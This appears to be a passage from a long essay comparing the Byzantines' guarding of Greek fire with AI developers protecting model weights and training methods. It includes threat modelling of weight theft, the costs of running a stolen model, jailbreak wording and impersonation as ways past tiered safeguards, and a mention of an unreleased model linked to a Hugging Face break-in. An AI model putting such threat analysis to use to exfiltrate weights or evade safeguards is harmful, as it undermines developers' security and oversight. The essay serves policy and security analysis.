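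By the late twelfth century such recipes were in books. Al-Tarsusi included one in a treatise on weapons he wrote for Saladin, the sultan of Egypt and Syria. The recipe is for an incendiary thrown by a siege engine. The maker cooks tar with resin, sulphur and animal fats, including dolphin fat, then adds about a tenth part of petroleum before use and puts the mixture in a clay pot. The weapon needed no pump, sealed tank or ship, and a siege engine could throw the pot much farther than a siphon could spray.

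The siphon had advantages at sea, where a crew could sweep the jet along an enemy deck, whereas a pot thrown at a moving ship often missed. It had few advantages on land, where the Arabs mostly fought the Byzantines, and the pot was better for burning siege towers and houses. According to Christides in *The Odyssey of the Andalusian Conquerors of Crete*, the Arabs combined Greek fire with an early form of gunpowder after the twelfth century, drawing on Chinese technology. Their weapons were by then much more advanced than a tenth-century siphon.

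The crusaders called these weapons "Greek fire" too, which has confused the history. Jean de Joinville, a French nobleman who fought in Egypt in 1249–1250, describes a "Greek fire" that flew through the air like a dragon, thundered, and had a tail as big as a great spear. This could describe a thrown projectile, but not a stream from a tube. His account is good evidence that Muslim forces used incendiaries, but it isn't evidence that the Egyptians had learned the Byzantine secret.

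Defences were even easier to obtain than substitutes. A captain who knew the weapon's range could keep beyond it if his ship was fast enough. Wet coverings for woodwork were already more than a thousand years old. Kokoszko and Leszka note that Thucydides describes fresh hides protecting timber from burning arrows in the fifth century BC. Medieval writers name vinegar, sand and old urine among the few things that would put out Greek fire. Vinegar is mostly water, and its reputation may owe less to chemistry than to the felt or leather soaked in it, which would have kept burning oil off dry timber for a while.

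The Bulgarians had learned to put out the fire by 1002–1003, when Byzantine ships used it to attack the fortress of Vidin on the Danube. The Byzantine churchman Michael of Devol, in a note on John Skylitzes's chronicle, credits the Bulgarian commanders with great experience because they put out the "Median fire" using a single huge vessel. How the vessel worked is unclear. Kokoszko and Leszka rightly point out that this does not prove the Bulgarians knew the formula. But they did not need the formula to put out the fire, and a secret weapon is less useful against a defender who can counter it.

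### The last battles

The last detailed description of Greek fire in a sea battle is of a fight with a Pisan fleet near Rhodes in 1099. Anna Komnene, who was a girl at the time and wrote decades later, says that her father Alexios I fitted his ships' tubes with the gilded heads of lions and other animals, so that the beasts seemed to vomit the flames. The first Byzantine commander to attack shot badly and wasted his fire. Another, whose ship had become entangled with an enemy ship, set the enemy ship alight and then burned three more. She writes that the Pisans were terrified of a fire that could be aimed downwards or sideways.

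Anna is unlikely to be neutral about her father's victories, but the wasted shot does not flatter him, which makes that detail more believable. So in 1099 the Byzantines still had the liquid, the machine and at least some crews who could use them. The Pisans, though experienced sailors, apparently had nothing similar.

Charles also counts the defence of Dyrrhachium, on the coast of modern Albania, in 1108, but the defenders blew a burning resin mixture through reeds, which was probably a different weapon. They were fighting in a tunnel under the walls, where a siphon would have been awkward and dangerous, so their use of resin is only weak evidence that they had no Greek fire to spare.

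References to Greek fire become rarer in the twelfth century. In 1203 the army of the Fourth Crusade reached Constantinople in Venetian ships, and in April 1204 it sacked the city. No account of the siege reports Greek fire. The defenders tried to burn the Venetian fleet by setting fire to ordinary ships and letting the wind carry them towards it, but Venetian sailors went out in boats and towed most of them clear. The defenders would hardly have relied on the wind if they had a working flamethrower, so the empire had probably lost the use of the weapon by then, though it may still have known how to make it.

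### Why the Byzantines stopped using it

One explanation is that the Byzantines ran out of suitable oil. Charles reports that Haldon's team needed a light, runny crude from the region between the Black Sea and the Caspian, and a thicker oil might not have sprayed well. The Byzantines could therefore have lost the weapon by losing a few wells. Although Charles describes the region as Byzantine territory at the time, Tmutorakan, the best-known place on Constantine VII's list, lay outside the empire even when Constantine wrote, so the Byzantines must have bought oil there or obtained it by agreement. The timing also fits poorly, because they were still burning Pisan ships in 1099, after Turkish armies had overrun most of Asia Minor in the 1070s and 1080s.

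The decline of the fleet explains the events of 1203 better. Pryor (2017) says in *The Dromōn and the Byzantine navy* that the dromon disappeared in the twelfth century because it was inferior to the galleys of the western Europeans. Greek fire had a short range, so it was little use on a ship that could not catch its target. Neglect weakened the fleet further. Niketas Choniates, a senior Byzantine official who lived through the siege, accuses the admiral Michael Stryphnos of selling off the navy's sails and anchors. He says that when the crusaders arrived, the government could find only about twenty rotten, worm-eaten vessels. Choniates hated the regime, but the result of the siege suggests that he did not exaggerate much.

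The third explanation is that the Byzantines forgot how to make or use the fire. Kokoszko and Leszka think the supply of ingredients dwindled until the knowledge disappeared too. The decline of the fleet could equally have caused the loss, because much of the skill was learned through practice and siphon crews without dromons could not train successors. Keeping the method in one city and not writing it down would have made the loss more likely.

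These explanations predict different things. If oil was the problem, the government would have kept building fireships and looking for other fuels, and the weapon would have disappeared from land warfare at the same time. If the fleet was the problem, the weapon would have come back with the next good fleet. If people had forgotten the method, money and oil together could not have brought it back.

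After Michael VIII retook Constantinople from the westerners in 1261, he rebuilt the navy, but there is no good evidence that it used siphons. This suggests that a shortage of ships was not the only reason Greek fire disappeared, though it may have started the process. By 1261 anyone who had worked a siphon in the 1180s was dead or very old. Michael might also have decided that the weapon was useless against Italian galleys, and the sources do not record whether anyone tried to revive it.

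Three kinds of evidence could settle more of this, but historians have found none of them. Fleet inventories survive from the tenth century, and one from the 1180s that listed siphons but no liquid would favour the oil explanation. A wreck with a siphon aboard would be more useful, especially if some residue had survived, because chemists can often match petroleum to the region it came from. Heavy local oil in a late siphon would suggest that the Byzantines had lost their usual supply, and good Caucasian oil would rule that out for the date of the wreck. The best evidence of forgetting would be an official's complaint that the old masters had died and nobody could do their work.

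### Guarded, or hard to copy, or not worth copying

The same problem arises in explaining why the secret lasted for centuries. A secret may survive because its keepers guard it well, because rivals lack the materials, or because rivals have little use for it. Good guarding was the main reason only if a rival had the materials and wanted the weapon but still failed to make it. If the main reason was a lack of materials, rivals with oil and suitable ships should have succeeded. If it was a lack of need, rivals should have ignored the weapon even when they had everything needed to make it.

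Arab states had plenty of oil, from Iraq to the Caspian, and ships much like the dromon, so a lack of materials cannot explain why they did not use siphons more. Either the Byzantine precautions worked or the Arabs were content with fire pots. The precautions did not work completely, because in 827 the Arabs obtained a fireship and possibly a rebel admiral's trained crews. But it is also hard to see why the Arabs would have been content with fire pots after losing fleet after fleet to the siphon. Both explanations may be partly right, because the siphon may have been hard enough to copy that it was not worth the trouble when a cheaper weapon was available.

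The Rus' had a stronger motive to acquire Greek fire. The Byzantines burned their fleet in 941, and Leo the Deacon, a tenth-century historian, says that the Rus' besieged at Dorostolon on the Danube in 971 were terrified of the Byzantine ships because they remembered that defeat. The Rus' attacked Constantinople again in 1043, and the Byzantines burned their ships again. By then princes of the Rus' had ruled Tmutorakan, with its oil wells, for about half a century. They had oil and a strong reason to want the weapon, but no source shows them spraying it. Secrecy may have helped prevent this, but the Rus' may have lacked suitable ships and bronze-workers more than the recipe, since the small boats they took to sea would have been poor platforms for a heated siphon.

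The Pisans had good galleys but no large supply of suitable oil near home, so the materials explanation fits them quite well. A lack of need better explains the later Italian fleets. If Pryor is right that western galleys had outclassed the dromon in the twelfth century, the Italians had little reason to copy a weapon that was failing to protect the Byzantines. He also says the dromon and its fire gave the Byzantines superiority over the Russians for five centuries, but only partial superiority over Muslim fleets. The secret was therefore most useful against the Russians, who were least able to reproduce the weapon.

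How long the secret lasted therefore depends on the rival and on what counts as the secret. The Bulgarians had the object by 812. The Arabs may have had some of the skill by 827, about 150 years after Kallinikos, and perhaps a working imitation by 904. There is no firm evidence that any rival ever had the full Byzantine system.

The lack of firm evidence that anyone else built siphons is a weak basis for saying that nobody did. Suppose a historian starts with even odds that some Arab fleet built its own, and guesses that such a fleet had a 30 per cent chance of leaving a clear description that still survives. Finding no genuine description is certain if the fleet never existed and 70 per cent likely if it did, so the lack of one lowers the odds from 1:1 to 0.7:1, or the probability from 50 to about 41 per cent. The probability would fall to 10 per cent only if such a fleet had an 89 per cent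 chance of leaving a surviving description.

Such a high survival rate is hard to believe, because the Byzantines themselves left only a handful of descriptions and one picture of Greek fire, even though they used it for about five hundred years, boasted about it, and won famous battles with it.

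## Holding the object without knowing how to make it

In November 812 the Bulgarian ruler Krum took Mesembria, a Byzantine port on the Black Sea (now Nesebar, Bulgaria). Theophanes reports that the Bulgarians found 36 brass siphons there and a large stock of the liquid. A dromon warship usually carried one siphon, so this was enough to arm a fair-sized fleet. Yet no source describes the Bulgarians spraying Greek fire at anyone, that year or later.

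Theophanes places the find at Mesembria and mentions the earlier fall of Debeltos, another town that Krum had captured, only in passing. Kokoszko and Leszka correct those who place the find at Debeltos, a mistake that even Pryor and Jeffreys make.

### What the Bulgarians learned at Mesembria

The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov cautiously argued in 2007 and 2010 that the Bulgarians gained the secret along with the siphons. They already knew what the weapon could do, because they had fought beside the Byzantines during the Arab siege of Constantinople in 717–718. Nikolov thinks the ingredients were scarce but obtainable in Bulgaria. Kokoszko and Leszka accept that the Bulgarians captured everything they needed to use the fire, but raise four objections to the idea that the Bulgarians knew how to use it or make more.

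One explanation for why the Bulgarians did not use the weapon is that they had no navy. The siphons came from warships and were probably too cumbersome to use on land without alteration, and no source mentions that anyone altered them. This is a good explanation, but it would hold even if the Bulgarians had known the full recipe, so it is not evidence that they failed to understand the weapon.

For the same reason, the lack of later records of Bulgarians using Greek fire is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest event that might show them using it is the emperor Basil II's siege of the fortress of Moria, which historians date to 986, 1004 or 1015–1016, at least 174 years after Mesembria. The Byzantine writer Kekaumenos says that the defenders came out at night with torches, resin and devices called *pyrekboloi*, and burned the timber inside the Byzantine siege wall. Nobody knows what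 the devices were. Kekaumenos does not mention liquid fire, and he lists the resin separately, so Kokoszko and Leszka doubt that it was an ingredient of anything. The gap in the records may therefore be even longer. Krum had an obvious opportunity to use the weapon in the summer of 813, when his army stood outside Constantinople, and Byzantine chroniclers would probably have recorded an attack with their own weapon. The lack of records is good evidence that the Bulgarians did not use the siphons, but if they had no ships, it is little evidence of what they knew.

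Kokoszko and Leszka also doubt that the Bulgarians could have worked the siphons. An untrained crew would not have known how hot to make the liquid or at what pressure to open the valve, and modern scholars have struggled to rebuild the device. The comparison with modern scholars is not quite fair, because Haldon's team had only texts and one picture, while the Bulgarians had 36 siphons to take apart. The Bulgarians may also have had prisoners who could demonstrate the siphons.

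The objection about the recipe is the strongest because it does not depend on ships and would hold even if a prisoner had taught the Bulgarians to operate the siphons. Mesembria probably held only ready-mixed liquid for the warships stationed there, and nothing suggests that anyone in the town knew how to make it. The Bulgarians could have recognised the main ingredients by sight and smell, but not the proportions. They could perhaps have found workable proportions by trial and error, but only with a steady supply of suitable oil. Without that supply, the siphons would have been useless once the stock ran out.

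### What the bomb-makers could not write down

Kokoszko and Leszka's argument relies on the concept of tacit knowledge. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed it in the mid-twentieth century, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which two sociologists quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* define as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols".

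In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, and that a country that stopped designing them for long enough would partly lose the ability. If they are right, a spy who steals the plans of a bomb still lacks some of the knowledge needed to make one, much like Krum with his siphons.

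MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, describes how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated the work. By early 1943 they understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough to teach it to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium, and had advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason. The laboratory's first plan was for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that nobody had foreseen.

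The Soviet Union and Britain then tried to copy the American bomb. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, but none of its members had worked there. The team still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, and its leader, Yuli Khariton, said his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The British had Fuchs and other Los Alamos veterans, who wrote a manual from memory, but they still took five years and changed the design. In 1944 Britain planned for an atomic research staff of fewer than 400, for both reactors and bombs, but by early 1952 it had more than 5,000.

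These figures exaggerate the importance of skill, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material. A country that received both the plans and the material would be a better test, and Pakistan may have been one. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. If the reports are true, this is stronger evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than the Soviet case.

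Dennis also cites the second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down but whose first two tests failed in 1953. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. However, Livermore had chosen to test a new kind of bomb, so its failures do not show that copying an existing design would have been hard.

The main objection is that the first Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian nuclear tests all worked, as far as anyone knows. If bomb-making depended on skills that only experienced designers had, some of these tests should have failed. MacKenzie concedes that this counts against a strong version of the argument. These countries may have succeeded because they had spent years acquiring the skills for themselves. That would mean that skill mattered, but also that a lack of it did not keep determined states out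 for good.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that earlier programmes show a newcomer roughly how hard the task is, that engineers can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons, and that there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb. Dennis similarly concludes that a country without the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but will not usually have to give up. Even a delay can be valuable, because it gives other governments time to respond.

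MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that about two generations without practice might be enough for the tacit knowledge involved in making nuclear bombs to be lost. The Byzantines had gone longer than that without practice when Michael VIII built his new fleet. Even if he had found an old Greek fire siphon, his engineers might have had to reinvent much of the technique.

### A thief with a trillion weights

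Manufacturers can build a good deal of tacit knowledge into equipment, as Dennis shows with the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, PCR worked in many laboratories only because each had one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine that does it, and staff need only learn to run the machine. A file of weights takes this much further than a siphon did. The developer's engineers need rare skills to train a model, but people who have none of them can use the finished model.

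A thief would still need computing equipment to use a stolen AI model, just as a captor of Greek fire would need a navy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and the chips must hold all of it in fast memory to answer questions at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200 AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need fifteen chips. Two servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave about 250 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Engineers can also round the weights to half a byte each, usually with a small loss of quality, which shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and lets the model run on one server.

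Such servers cost several hundred thousand dollars each, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. At $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost $48 an hour. Almost any company, university or well-funded criminal group could afford that, as could any large state. The estimate is uncertain because the leading closed developers do not publish their models' sizes, and a larger model would need more chips. A thief who wanted thousands of copies working at once, for instance to search large amounts of software for flaws, would need many more servers. Still, a lack of hardware would hinder a thief much less than the lack of a fleet hindered Krum.

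Using a stolen model also takes some skill, but the skill is not secret. Thousands of engineers run large open-weight models with free software, and most of what they know would apply to a stolen model. The Bulgarians, by contrast, had no experienced siphon operators to hire, because every experienced crew belonged to the Byzantine navy. A closed model might be built in an unusual way and need the developer's own program to run properly. This could delay a thief who had only the weights, but it probably would not stop a competent team for long.

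Stolen model weights would not run out, however much the thief practised with them. Seeing no sign of their use would be even less reassuring than in the Bulgarian case, because the Byzantines knew they had lost Mesembria and what had been stored there. A developer whose weights have been copied still has the original, and may not notice the theft if the thief uses the model discreetly.

The objection about the recipe is the strongest. A thief could adapt a stolen model, as users of open-weight models do, but could not rebuild it or train a better one. The stolen model would fall behind as the developer released stronger ones, but it would not become harmless. If it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen when it was stolen, it could still do so five years later unless defences had improved.

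But a model, unlike a jar of Greek fire, can help make its own successor. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies' internal models increasingly do the research for the next generation, so the effects of one security failure could carry over into later generations. A thief could use such a model as a research assistant and ask it about methods its makers had never published. How much it could reveal is uncertain, since a model does not automatically have information about how it was trained. The thief would also need far more computing power to train a new model than to run the stolen one.

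### How safe the weights are

In 2024 the American research institute RAND set out five levels of security for weights, from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states, and judged that the highest level was not yet achievable. Developers have since tightened their security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its strongest model. Its policy aimed to stop most attackers, including ordinary criminal groups, but did not require the measures to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. A developer can therefore meet its own security standard and still be exposed to the rivals with the most money, chips and skilled staff to exploit a stolen model.

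Acharya and Delaney are most worried about models that the public never sees. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model, good enough to win a gold medal in the most prestigious international mathematics competition, that it did not plan to release for months. Acharya and Delaney call this hidden frontier both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability, because internal models are the first to develop dangerous abilities such as hacking and designing biological weapons. They want companies to protect these models better and tell outsiders more about them.

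Public assessments of how well companies protect model weights remain general, partly because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. But a company that says nothing is asking everyone else to take its word. The Byzantine record suggests where to look for weak points. The Byzantines made Greek fire in the capital, but the weapon was useful only near the enemy, so they kept siphons in a frontier port and lost them there. A company that sells access to a model similarly has to run copies of it on many computers, often in several data centres. A model that only its own staff use can stay in fewer places, which should make it easier to guard, although it is also a more attractive target.

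### Recovering the recipe from the product

If AI models can supply missing skill, a captor may soon learn much more from an object than Krum did from the siphons. Some of the best evidence for this comes from video games. Programmers write a game as source code, which people can read and change, and then convert it into machine instructions. Customers buy the instructions without the source code. Hobbyists have long tried to reconstruct the source code by "matching decompilation", in which they write new code until it converts into exactly the same instructions as the original game.

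Reverse engineering even a moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that decomp.dev, a website that hosted tools and tracked progress for such projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing because AI had overrun the community. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code. One person with an AI subscription could now attempt work that once required people with different skills to collaborate. Other people were using AI to produce mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products.

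Skill still affected the results. Encounter said AI sped up the work when it had "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but complained that opportunists were rushing out barely working versions of games. A copy that barely works may still be enough for someone who wants to do harm.

Decompilation suits AI unusually well because a computer can compare the new instructions with the old ones almost at once and show exactly where they differ. The model can therefore test and revise its guesses thousands of times. A guess about how a developer trained a model is much harder to check, because testing it would mean training another model. Even a good match would not prove the guess right, since different methods can produce models with similar abilities. The hobbyists' success therefore suggests that secrets inside ordinary software, including the programs developers use to run their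 models, are at risk, but it is weaker evidence that the training recipe is.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is a harder test, because a model can give a novice instructions but cannot do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless one used in research.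 Their only training was in safety and, before being assigned to a group, in how to use AI models. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a novice can learn more about handling cells by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

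AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial was too small to give a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

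The more serious limitation is that the participants used mid-2025 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to see where the participants went wrong. The DNA task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had asked for both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and that 12 of those succeeded.

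This changes the apparent size of the skill barrier. If 56 people had a workable plan and 12 succeeded, poor manual skill and bad luck stopped nearly four out of five. If only 29 had a workable plan, the success rate was 41 per cent. Novices in general might do worse, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the difference suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find a larger effect, which is plausible but untested.

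Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, colleagues of theirs at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, even though they were given materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working in secret would have to obtain.

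Newer models also have weaknesses that better instructions for novices would not fix. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists chose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good choice. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. The scoring may be a little harsh, because it was based on the laboratory's own decision and another choice could have been just as good.

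Nuclear weapons designers call this kind of skill judgment. Dennis says an excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to acquire enough of it to become a good designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War. Engineers who train frontier models need similar judgment to decide which of many promising ideas deserves an expensive training run. A thief would not find that judgment in a file of weights. The stolen model could supply it only if it were better at choosing experiments than the agents that Reilly and colleagues tested.

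## What a closed AI release keeps back and what escapes through use

Most people who want something from a frontier model don't need to steal its weights, because the developer will sell them answers. The Byzantine state never had customers for Greek fire, but an AI developer lets huge numbers of strangers use the model it is guarding, so it has to decide what to keep from them. It can withhold the weights, the methods and data that produced them, some of the model's abilities, or the whole model.

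### One model, two levels of access

Every closed release withholds the weights. Withholding some of a model's abilities from some customers is newer. The clearest case is the model that Anthropic sells to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2 and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the difference is that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations working in either field apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

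Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the arrangement as it began in June. If a Fable customer asked about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Even at that rate, most of the alarms are probably false. If the safeguards trigger in 4 per cent of sessions and one session in 10,000 involves a real attacker, 10,000 sessions produce 400 alarms, of which at most one stops an attacker.

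The model that Fable customers use still has the abilities Anthropic withholds from them, as if the Byzantines had sold warships with a padlocked siphon on board. An attacker can use those abilities without stealing anything, either by finding wording that gets past the safeguards or by getting through the verification programme as an impostor.

OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company's Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that OpenAI would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Such limits can loosen quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from restricting its first Mythos model to selling a public version in less than three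 months.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that does not trust its safeguards can keep the whole model to itself. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all.

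Anonymous sources can exaggerate, but ten days later Anthropic published figures that support them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, released the company's scores on an index that combines many tests of ability into one scale. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, scored 179.4, while three internal models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The best internal model was therefore 6.9 points ahead of the best public one, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which were released about two months apart. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner because Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased November model.

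Outsiders cannot query an internal model, so they cannot get forbidden answers from it or train their own model on its outputs. Its results can still get out. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Every rival now knows that a model can do this, and can study the proof. An internal model may also pass some of its ability on to a public one. If Anthropic used Model 2's data to train the models it sells, its customers already have access to some of Model 2's abilities.

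Keeping a model secret doesn't stop it from doing harm. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Why the methods may be worth more than the weights

Along with Anthropic's figures, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training a model rather than more computing power, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, which is lower than outsiders had usually guessed.

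An H200 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours, which at $3 an hour would cost a little over $200 million. Many large companies and most governments could afford that, but they would find it much harder to acquire the methods needed to produce a frontier model from such a run.

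The estimate has two weaknesses. First, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that it covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Second, the final training run uses only part of the computing power a developer needs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating artificial training data and the later stages of training.

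Those later stages provide some of the best evidence for the value of methods. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. 机器之心 gives figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Part of o1's advantage came from writing out long reasoning before it answered, but OpenAI first had to discover how to train a model to do that usefully. A thief who took GPT-4o's weights in mid-2024 would have had something close to the starting point for o1, but would not have known how to train it further to get o1's results.

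According to Anthropic's own scores, someone who stole Fable 5 in June 2026 would by November have had a model 9.5 points behind the best public Claude model and 16.4 points behind the best internal one. A thief who took the training methods instead could have kept making better models, with enough chips.

Many thieves would gain little from stolen training methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in method pay off only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A criminal group could do almost nothing with such a technique and would much rather have the weights. A rival company, or a state with large data centres, would gain more from the technique. The methods are therefore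 probably the more valuable secret for staying ahead of rivals, but the weights still matter more for keeping a dangerous ability away from small groups.

### What METR could not publish

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the assessment made clear how closely the company guards its methods. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

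METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a note about what Anthropic removed. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the gaps hard to describe without revealing the information. Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models also has a private and a public version, and METR saw the private one for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

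According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence METR saw included figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power that went into each, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. The published version leaves out the analysis of what might slow the research down. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

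The best evidence about how fast AI is advancing can also help a competitor speed it up, so some of that evidence is withheld and the public has to take METR's conclusion partly on trust. Foreign envoys who asked about Greek fire were told a story about an angel, but METR at least kept the right to tell readers that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it.

### One court against many companies

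The Byzantine government alone decided who made Greek fire, where they made it and who carried it. It may also have deliberately divided the knowledge among specialists. No Byzantine competitor was working on the same weapon, whereas several AI companies are now working on much the same problems and often find similar solutions. If five companies know a method, keeping it secret depends on the least careful of them.

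If each of the five companies has a one in ten chance of leaking the method in any year, the chance that it stays secret is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, for one year and about 21 per cent for three years. With a single company at the same yearly risk, the three-year chance would be 73 per cent. The one in ten is invented, but at any such rate, adding companies makes the secret less safe.

People carry methods from one company to another. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids engineers to take files to a new employer, but they still remember which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI, and several of them had worked on GPT-3. The Byzantines also owed Greek fire, or at least an improvement to it, to a man who arrived from enemy territory,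 though AI researchers can join a competitor without having to flee. In February 2026, so many employees were leaving xAI that Axios (2026) joked about the difficulty of keeping up with the announcements.

Some employees also talk to journalists. More than two dozen people told Mills about the internal debates, but the published article contains nothing that would help a rival train a model. People worried about safety have much more reason to reveal that a dangerous model exists than to reveal how to build one.

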